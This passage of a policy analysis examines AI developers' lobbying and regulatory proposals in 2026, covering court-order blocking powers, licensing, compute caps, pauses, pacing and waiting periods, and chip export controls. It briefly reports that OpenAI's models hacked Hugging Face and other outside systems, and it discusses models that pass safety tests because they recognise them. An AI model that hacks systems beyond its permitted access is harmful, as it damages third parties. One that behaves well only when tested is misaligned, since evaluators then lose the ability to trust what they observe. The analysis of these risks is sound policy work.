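This account is plausible, and it makes the draft weaker evidence of what Amodei personally wanted. It is less reassuring about how Anthropic lobbies. Congressional staff could have copied the text into a real bill whatever the intent behind it, and the spokesperson had described its contents as policies that Congress should act on. Anthropic says AI could soon threaten humanity, yet it sent legislators a text that would have overridden the country's main frontier safety laws without its chief executive having checked it.

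Amodei is no longer sure that Anthropic will draft more legislation. He says it will instead support other people's bills or try to amend them, depending on how well they fit the five principles reported in Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Anthropic will have an early chance to do so, because Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

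### Whether going to court makes an agency stricter

In the December post, Amodei defends requiring a court order. He argues that an agency with arbitrary power over releases is never forced to follow a disciplined procedure, and so may approve them too easily. In his view, an agency that must justify its decisions, to a court for instance, tends to be more rigorous and stricter in practice, so a rule that sounds weak could turn out to be strong. He admits that Anthropic is biased here, but asks critics not to dismiss the argument for that reason.

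The government's treatment of Anthropic supports part of Amodei's argument. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid the company to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced it to withdraw all public access. Bullock describes the decision as a scramble, based on powers of doubtful legality and with no due process for the company. The department didn't have to explain itself to a judge first, and it was not very disciplined. But if it erred, it was too harsh, while Amodei's argument predicts that such an agency will be too lenient.

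A regulator with the power to act quickly can still be lenient. The FAA can ground an aircraft on its own authority, yet in March 2019 it let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying for two days after China had grounded it following the second fatal crash in five months. Still, the FAA would hardly have acted sooner if it had also needed a judge's permission.

Cimino chose workplace safety as the comparison, and it suits Anthropic better. When workers face imminent danger, the Secretary of Labor has to petition a federal district court for an order, much as Commerce would under the draft. But a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has notice of the case. Mowshowitz thinks this amounts to acting first and arguing later, with a "fig leaf". He also objects that workplace dangers are ordinary, so officials can weigh harms against benefits, while losing control of an advanced AI system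 might be irreversible.

In mines, by contrast, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out of the affected area immediately, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. The inspector still has to justify the order, but the miners are safe in the meantime. Amodei's point about rigour is therefore a good reason to make officials defend their decisions before a judge, but it doesn't justify making them wait for a ruling before they act. Rigour also doesn't require the judge to ignore the expertise of Commerce and the evaluators, or to consider only the harm from blocking a model.

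His argument also fits agencies that approve products before sale better than it fits the draft. If a drug regulator is reluctant to act, a new drug stays off the market. Under the draft, developers could release models without permission, so if Commerce was reluctant to go to court, a dangerous model would stay in use. That reluctance is quite likely. Bullock wrote in July that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. The FRONTIER Act shares this weakness because it relies on the same official, but under it he could at least act in a day if he changed his mind.

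The better argument for involving a court is protection against abuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted in June that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk. An administration that disliked a developer could use a blocking power to punish it or extract favours, and the most cautious developer might be the first target. Mowshowitz, who also takes this danger seriously, would let the government take a model down first and let the developer challenge the order quickly in court. This would limit the abuse without leaving the model in use during the challenge.

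### Anthropic's public positions and its private text

Amodei says that Anthropic's private advocacy matches what it publishes. On the power to block models, he is nearly right. The draft used the weaker of the June framework's options, in which the agency has to sue, and it resembles what Anthropic had asked for over SB 1047. But anyone who had read only that Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models would have expected something stronger.

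The draft's preemption clause clearly differed from Anthropic's earlier position. In June, the company said that state rules should stay unless Congress matched or exceeded the rigour of Anthropic's own proposal (Quartz, 2026). The draft let evaluators certify themselves, so it did not meet that standard, at least compared with the Massachusetts bill the company was supporting at the time. Anthropic has since admitted that the preemption clause was too broad. The two mistakes Amodei acknowledged did not include the draft's lack of a power to update the rules.

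The earlier worked example allows a rough estimate of how much the draft should matter. In that example, publishing the framework raised an observer's belief that Anthropic will push for costly rules from 50% to 60%. If a company that will push for such rules is a third as likely as one that won't to circulate a weaker text in private, the draft lowers that belief to 33%. The draft is weaker evidence if it was mostly a careless translation of the framework. Suppose a company that will push for costly rules has a 40% chance of making such a mistake, and one that won't has a 60% chance of producing the same text. The draft then lowers the observer's belief to 50%, where it was before the framework was published.

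Which figure is more accurate depends on what Anthropic would have done if nobody had leaked the draft. Cimino promised to revise it only after the public criticism, and Amodei discovered its faults only after Politico published it. He says he would probably have made a serious bill public himself. The offices that received this draft had no assurance that he would, and neither did the states whose laws it would have overridden.

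## Licensing, compute caps, pauses and pacing

Under the bill Anthropic drafted, a model would have stayed in use until officials proved to a judge that it was dangerous. Pessimists prefer licences, compute caps and pauses because these would hold AI development back without requiring such proof. Pacing, which Anthropic now favours, would slow development without stopping it.

### Licensing

OpenAI once called for AI developers to be licensed. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain capability level and revoke the licence of any company that broke the agency's safety standards. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed licensing the same month, but Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it would rather leave AI to existing regulators, with advice from a central technical agency.

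Under a licensing system, a developer would apply for a licence by showing the agency its test results and security measures. To enforce the rule, the agency could forbid cloud companies from renting large numbers of chips to anyone without a licence.

Amodei told the same subcommittee in July 2023 that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders and by the government's national security experts. Such a rule would amount to a licence for release, though not for training. He also warned that the science of testing was in its infancy and asked Congress to fund it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still cites this testimony as an example of the regulation Anthropic has supported. But Anthropic now asks for less on testing before release than its chief executive did in 2023, because the framework it published in June 2026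 would let a developer release a model before the outside evaluator had examined it.

OpenAI retreated further. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. By June 2026 the company had partly reversed its position. It accepted government tests before release but did not accept that the government should have the power to block a release.

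Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons, since Chinese developers had become much stronger competitors by 2025. But OpenAI also had far more revenue to lose by then. In 2023, no licensing bill was close to passing in Congress, so his support had almost no consequences for the company. Both explanations fit, so his 2023 endorsement was always weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept.

Licensing differs most from blocking power when the evidence is unclear. Suppose evaluators can't tell whether a model behaved well because it is safe or because it recognised the test. An agency that needs proof of danger to block a model would have to allow its release, while a licensing agency would withhold approval because the model hadn't been proved safe. Pessimists expect many tests of very powerful models to be inconclusive in this way. But a licensing agency would also hold back harmless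 models whenever doubt remained, and it would have more chances to favour companies it liked.

### Compute caps

To enforce a compute cap, officials need to know how much computation a training run uses. The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, one multiplication and one addition, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it.

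A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters, trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens, therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 operations. That is just below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, and twice as much data would put it well above. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N counts only the ones in use. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later training stage for tasks such as solving problems and writing code, so a regulator would have to add that separately.

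A training run of this size is hard to hide. One Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 30,000 of them would need about three months. Inspectors could compare what a developer declares with its chip purchases and electricity bills. Hiding a run gets easier if dangerous models take fewer operations to train.

Frontier models already need fewer operations than most outsiders thought. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the figure along with data on how Anthropic's models have improved since 2023. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many of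 the models used far fewer.

In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. This matters legally because SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold. Another commenter points out that the word "most" means the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

SB 53 therefore doesn't treat most of 2026's Claude models as frontier models, however capable they are, and doesn't require transparency reports for them. If any Anthropic model has crossed the threshold, the company still counts as a frontier developer, but its main duties concern only models above it. Anthropic publishes reports on its smaller models anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods could lawfully publish none.

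A cap of 10^26 would have done even less, since it would have permitted most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic deserves some credit for warning in 2025 that SB 53's threshold might miss powerful models, and for using 10^25 in its June framework. But the public didn't learn how many of Anthropic's own models fell below the 10^26 threshold until three states had put that threshold into law and the House sponsors had copied it into the FRONTIER Act.

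The draft halt agreement's cap of 10^24 would still apply to the model in the example, which exceeds it 90 times over. Kaplan's figure is a bigger problem for plans that monitor only the largest clusters of chips. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. On backslashN's reading, Plan A would let developers publish better training methods, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored. If a frontier model needs less computation than the planners assumed, unmonitored smaller clusters could become dangerous sooner.

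OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have not backed a legal cap on training computation. The clearest support from a developer came in 2023 from Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, a small AI company in London. Conjecture was not training models anywhere near the frontier, so a cap would have restricted its larger rivals but barely affected Conjecture. Leahy may well have been sincere, but his support can't show how a frontier developer would behave.

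Some critics of the large developers now prefer another kind of cap, on the share of a company's computation that goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its computation for such research could use no more than 15% from January 2027, and would use the rest to serve customers or study safety. An independent auditor would check the accounts. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

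This cap doesn't weaken as training methods improve, and it would cost companies less than a complete halt because they could sell the computing power they no longer used for research. But they would have an incentive to relabel that research as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that companies can't evade this way. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research.

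Anthropic has taken a step towards the auditing half of the plan. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computation, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee it. The paper also gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers but does not commit the company to changing them.

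### Pauses

A pause bars developers from training more capable models for a fixed time or until they meet some condition. Enforcing one would require the same inspections as a compute cap and an agreed test of what counts as more capable.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. Musk signed it, then announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Altman said that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, but that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, and the large developers carried on without a pause.

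Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about research but a weaker one about politics, because governments could have used the time to negotiate a treaty or develop ways to monitor chips, neither of which requires a capable model.

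Hassabis has been more open to the idea. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Amodei was more doubtful at the time. He argued that month that slowing or stopping AI was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (2026).

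By late November Amodei had come to support slowing down but not stopping. In his second essay on pacing, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, reports that a week later, on 6 December, Amodei opposed a pause by Anthropic alone or by the American industry alone, but said he would support one that was truly global and verifiable. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that it would have to include China. This goes beyond the November essay. A verified global pause would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but it would still delay the benefits of AI, and he still thinks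 AI can be built safely.

His new position resembles Hassabis's. He would hold back if everyone else did, and otherwise race, which is what Carlsmith's stag hunt would predict for a player who takes the danger seriously. Such statements are useful because each player needs to know that the others would stop, but a company gives up little by making them. Amodei thinks a global pause is extremely unlikely, and a long one even less likely. He says people should try anyway, and he has supported an effort by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to reach an agreement on AI safety.

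Pessimists disagree with him most about who should act first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that American companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

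A three-month pause might do less harm than Amodei's opposition suggests. He says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, and the MIRI team estimated it at about six. On either figure, American companies would usually still be ahead after the pause. But their lead would be smaller, and if China didn't respond, they would have used that time on a signal instead of on safety work.

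### Pacing

The word "pacing" became common after July 2026, when employees of the leading companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By mid-September it had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control.

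The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter put senior people at rival companies on record as saying that the world may need these tools, though a pessimist would say that the tools are worth little without a decision to use them.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Two things had convinced him to slow down: AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents, if more capable and no better aligned, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

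1. Each developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, close to that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step. The second step needs help from governments, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei hoped that pacing could provide "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability.

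Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by that evening. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, had spoken against slowing down. The Trump administration soon dismissed the idea as a hoax.

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump reached a voluntary agreement with the companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. As Mascellino describes the accord, companies would monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team and an outside auditor would check the monitoring, overseen by a board committee. The accord would not slow development. Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps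 similar to embedded evaluators, but this overstates the similarity, because an outside auditor need not have anything like an employee's access. The accord allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. Basu reports that Amodei told journalists it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

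### The five principles and Anthropic's own steps

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a law on frontier AI and listed what Anthropic was already doing. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises both lists. The table pairs each principle with the nearest voluntary step.

| What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes redacted risk reports |
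| Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and a government power to block release, training or internal use | Has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Has begun working with them |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
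| Capability thresholds that block training or deployment until safety and security catch up | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027 |

The second principle is stronger than the bill that leaked in October. It covers training and internal use, and it would have officials act through "a well-defined administrative process", although Amodei defended court orders again a few days later. The fifth principle might amount to licensing if developers had to prove that their safety work had caught up, but only to another blocking power if an agency had to prove that it hadn't.

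The waiting period is the newest idea, at least from a developer. Parekh knows of no frontier company's chief executive who had previously asked for a legal limit on AI improving itself. California's officials had recommended a cap on recursive self-improvement twelve days before Anthropic's chief executive asked for one.

Suppose each new model lets a company do research 20% faster than the last one did. During a 60-day wait, its researchers keep using the old model and do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose only 10 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 30. The wait therefore delays research more as AI does more of the work, which is presumably why Amodei compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. The delays also add up, so after twelve models that each brought a 20% gain, the company would be four months behind.

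Detailed modelling gives a similar figure. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland's team also estimated the effects of Anthropic's training delay, and this section gives those estimates alongside Larsen and Dean's figures for the cap on research.

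| Measure | Median or rough estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

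These estimates are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not an independent check. Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. The figures for the longer wait are based on the assumption that the wait would apply to every small model improvement, which favors Amodei's proposal.

Still, it makes sense that a six-week delay would achieve so little. Anthropic has postponed one large training run but not the research behind it, so the run can use whatever the staff learn before it starts in January. The company also already has stronger models than the ones it sells. 凤凰网 reports that an unreleased model from November scored well above Fable 5.2, the best one on sale. Two or three days make almost no difference if, as Amodei fears, a disaster comes within 6 to 12 months of September.

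The delay may still do some good, because it is meant to improve alignment and protect the company's models from theft. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from its core research teams to safety and security work. Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem not to have minded, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's prices are weak evidence of what the steps will cost.

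A company can support a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone and adopt one of 14 days for itself without being inconsistent, because a developer that waits falls behind its rivals unless the law makes them wait too. The shorter wait also shows that the rule is workable, and Lifland values it as practice. But it doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept the longer wait if Congress were about to impose it.

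### OpenAI's response

Altman backed the September essay, and later that month he said OpenAI would delay going public until it could make confident decisions about safety. But on the day Brockman later signed the accord, OpenAI launched products designed to act more independently, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

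Its most concrete proposal came on 22 November, when Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

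A limit on loss would address the weakness in compute thresholds that Kaplan's figures showed. A developer that found a way to reach the same loss with a third of the computation would still reach the limit at the same point. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve in reply, but sees three drawbacks to a limit based on loss. One is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a company could stop just short of the limit and keep making its model more capable in that second stage.

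In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and their OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already written that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. OpenAI did not turn this into a proposal for legislation, and by 2025 it was asking for relief from state laws. Pachocki's version is also something each company would adopt for itself, so it falls short of the law Amodei now asks for.

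### How far this is from a halt

Pacing falls well short of what pessimists want. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 50, when only stopping would be safe. After the 14-day commitment, he raised the 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

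The disagreement is largely about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that today's models are good enough to learn from quickly. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe this, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if skilful work and moderate caution are enough. Lifland's team thinks that alignment will take many years and that an agreement with China is therefore necessary.

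How much a 126-day delay would help depends on which of these two views is right. It would supply almost a quarter of the time needed if alignment takes another 18 months of work, but about 3% if it takes ten years. Even on Amodei's view, the delay is shorter than the year or two he hoped for. The rest would have to come from the capability thresholds, or from an agency that used its discretion to make the wait much longer. Congress has not enacted any of this, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

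## Export controls on AI chips

Amodei's September plan included keeping controls on chip exports to China, which were already law. The United States has limited these exports since October 2022, and Anthropic has argued publicly for stricter limits since at least January 2025. Pessimists disagree about whether such limits help, because the politicians who support them mostly want America to win the race that pessimists want to stop.

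### Which chips and machines the controls cover

The rules identify chips mainly by a performance score, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H20, which scores about 2,400.

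A seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, for an export licence. The bureau reviews some chips under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses nearly every application, and reviews others case by case. An administration can therefore reopen a market without a vote in Congress by moving a chip to case-by-case review.

The controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips, since China could otherwise replace Nvidia's products with its own. The most important machines come from the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, so these limits depend partly on allied governments.

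### Sales that Trump allowed again

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. A rule published in January 2026 moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. Blackwell chips, the next generation, stayed off limits.

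By 11 May the bureau had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips under that rule for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000 of them. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports these figures, which a House committee released in November. At the rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second used earlier for the H100, 150,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days.

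Despite the approvals, Nvidia said it had made only limited shipments, and in November it said it had stopped sending H200s to China.

### Smuggling, renting and location checks

Smugglers typically buy chips for a country where they are legal, then move them to one where they are not. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, did this with advanced Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told senators on 3 December that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of its equipment. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials had also issued guidance to close a gap they feared had let Chinese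 firms buy Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries.

Renting chips abroad is simpler, because the chips never enter China. A Chinese developer can pay a data centre in Malaysia and train its model there over the internet. Controls on physical exports did not cover this, so the Commerce Department issued a rule against it on 16 November 2026. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements.

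Location checks would make smuggling harder. In one version, a trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance in km ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within about 500 km of it. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but could not speed it up enough to make a chip in Beijing appear to be in Singapore.

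If a smuggler disconnects the chip, officials learn that it is missing but not where it went. A location check also does not show who is renting the chip or what they are training, so it would not replace the November rule.

### Three bills in the defence package

Since an administration can relax its own rules, some members of Congress want to put stricter controls into law. They have attached three bills to the annual defence bill. The table lists their terms as reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

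| Bill | What it would do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; limit remote access | Administrations can reopen sales on their own |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling |
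| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines; require American permission to service restricted machines in China | China can buy tools and repairs from allied countries |

The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its name suggests. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), a company could comply through location signals, inspections or its own attestations. An attestation is only the company's word, so the Act's strength would depend largely on what the Commerce Department accepted.

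On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the bills to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the sponsors needed. As of early December, Congress had not yet passed the final version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### What Anthropic asked for

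Amodei set out his position in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just released R1, a cheap and capable model, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that R1's low cost fitted the usual trend in efficiency, and that companies spend such savings on stronger models, so they still want as many chips as they can get. He expected AI that surpassed almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If the controls kept China from getting that many, he argued, America and its allies might have such AI to themselves for a while, and might then keep their lead by using it to build better AI.

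In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and spend more on enforcement. It also wanted a lower limit on how many chips buyers in many other countries could import without a licence, which was then equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. In April it defended the Biden administration's worldwide system of chip limits and said smugglers had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed others with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as tall tales and said American firms should concentrate on innovation.

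Both incidents were real customs cases, but they involved small consumer parts, which are much easier to hide than a rack of AI servers. Anthropic was still right on the main point. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips into China. But Anthropic mostly failed to change policy in 2025. The administration cancelled Biden's system in May, and its restriction on the H20 lasted only three months.

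Anthropic kept arguing for export controls after Trump moved to loosen them. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. By September the company supported all three bills in the defence package. Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that Anthropic resigned from the Information Technology Industry Council, a large trade association, after the council asked Congress to remove the bills.

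### Where the other companies stand

Nvidia had the most to lose from export controls. A former congressional aide told Reuters that the company was the biggest opponent of the Chip Security and AI Overwatch acts (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, The Straits Times, 2026). In 2025, with White House backing, Nvidia successfully lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, an earlier measure that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

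Nvidia's public and private positions on tracking also seem to have differed. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that they could build the safeguards. According to Newsroom America, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the same mandates "potentially infeasible". Nvidia has since said it will require many of its overseas cloud customers to use software that can track its chips. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks, the main sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, suggested that Nvidia now claimed to support the kind of bill it had fought.

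Google and OpenAI both belong to ITI, which told Curi that its members were "aligned" against the bills. This is weaker evidence of the two companies' positions than a statement from either would be, though neither left the council in protest. In March 2025 Google had complained that Biden's system burdened American cloud providers too heavily. OpenAI supported a version of that system at the time, but Altman said a few months later that he doubted export controls alone would work.

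Microsoft's record is mixed. In February 2025 it asked the Trump administration to loosen the limits on chip exports to friendly countries, where it was building data centres. It later supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American cloud companies priority over Chinese ones for scarce chips. Its position on the 2026 bills is less clear.

### What Anthropic's support cost

The controls restrict chip sellers and foreign rivals, so they place little direct burden on Anthropic and may help it by weakening competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers.

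But Google and OpenAI would gain in the same ways and did not campaign for the bills. Anthropic also took some risks. Nvidia, one of its suppliers, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it, and Amodei made his North Korea comparison only two months later. Anthropic can risk annoying Nvidia more than most developers can, because it also trains on chips from Google and Amazon. Its stance also set it against the White House, which had approved the H200 sales, although there is no good evidence that the administration punished it for this in particular.

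Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice voluntarily in September 2025, when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which it says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

Together these choices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about China, but they do little to show that the company would accept strict limits on itself. That belief may even make the company less willing to accept them. Amodei wants to restrict chips because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and this is also his first reason for rejecting a pause.

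Anthropic's departure from ITI raises a similar doubt. In June the council praised the federal draft that would have overridden state AI laws, and Anthropic seems to have remained a member. Anthropic quit three months later over rules for other companies. However, praising a draft is less provocative than campaigning to remove three bills from a package that Congress was likely to pass.

Anthropic probably deserves only a little credit for the bills' progress. Conservative groups such as Heritage Action already supported the bills, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three before Anthropic left ITI. In November, Huang confirmed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He denies giving her sensitive information. Lawmakers told Reuters that the news made the bills more likely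 to pass.

### How much the controls have slowed China

Chinese developers want more chips than they can get. Sellers sought licences to supply more than 3.4 million H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, and smugglers would have little business if buyers could easily get what they needed in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in late 2025, it attributed the model's narrower knowledge partly to having used less computation than its American rivals.

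It is much harder to say how many months the controls have delayed Chinese developers. Estimates of the American lead don't measure this delay, because nobody knows how large the lead would be without the controls.

Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of the computation that an American one used for its latest model. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the Chinese developer could match that model in about 25 months without adding any chips. If it also doubled its computation every year, it would need only about 15 months. In this example, controls that prevented that growth would delay the developer by about ten months.

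The real effect is probably smaller. Chinese companies can learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models, and many restricted chips have reached China anyway. The controls may also matter less as training becomes more efficient. A smuggler or a foreign data centre could plausibly supply 30,000 H100s, which would have been enough to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. But developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, so a shortage would still hold them back.

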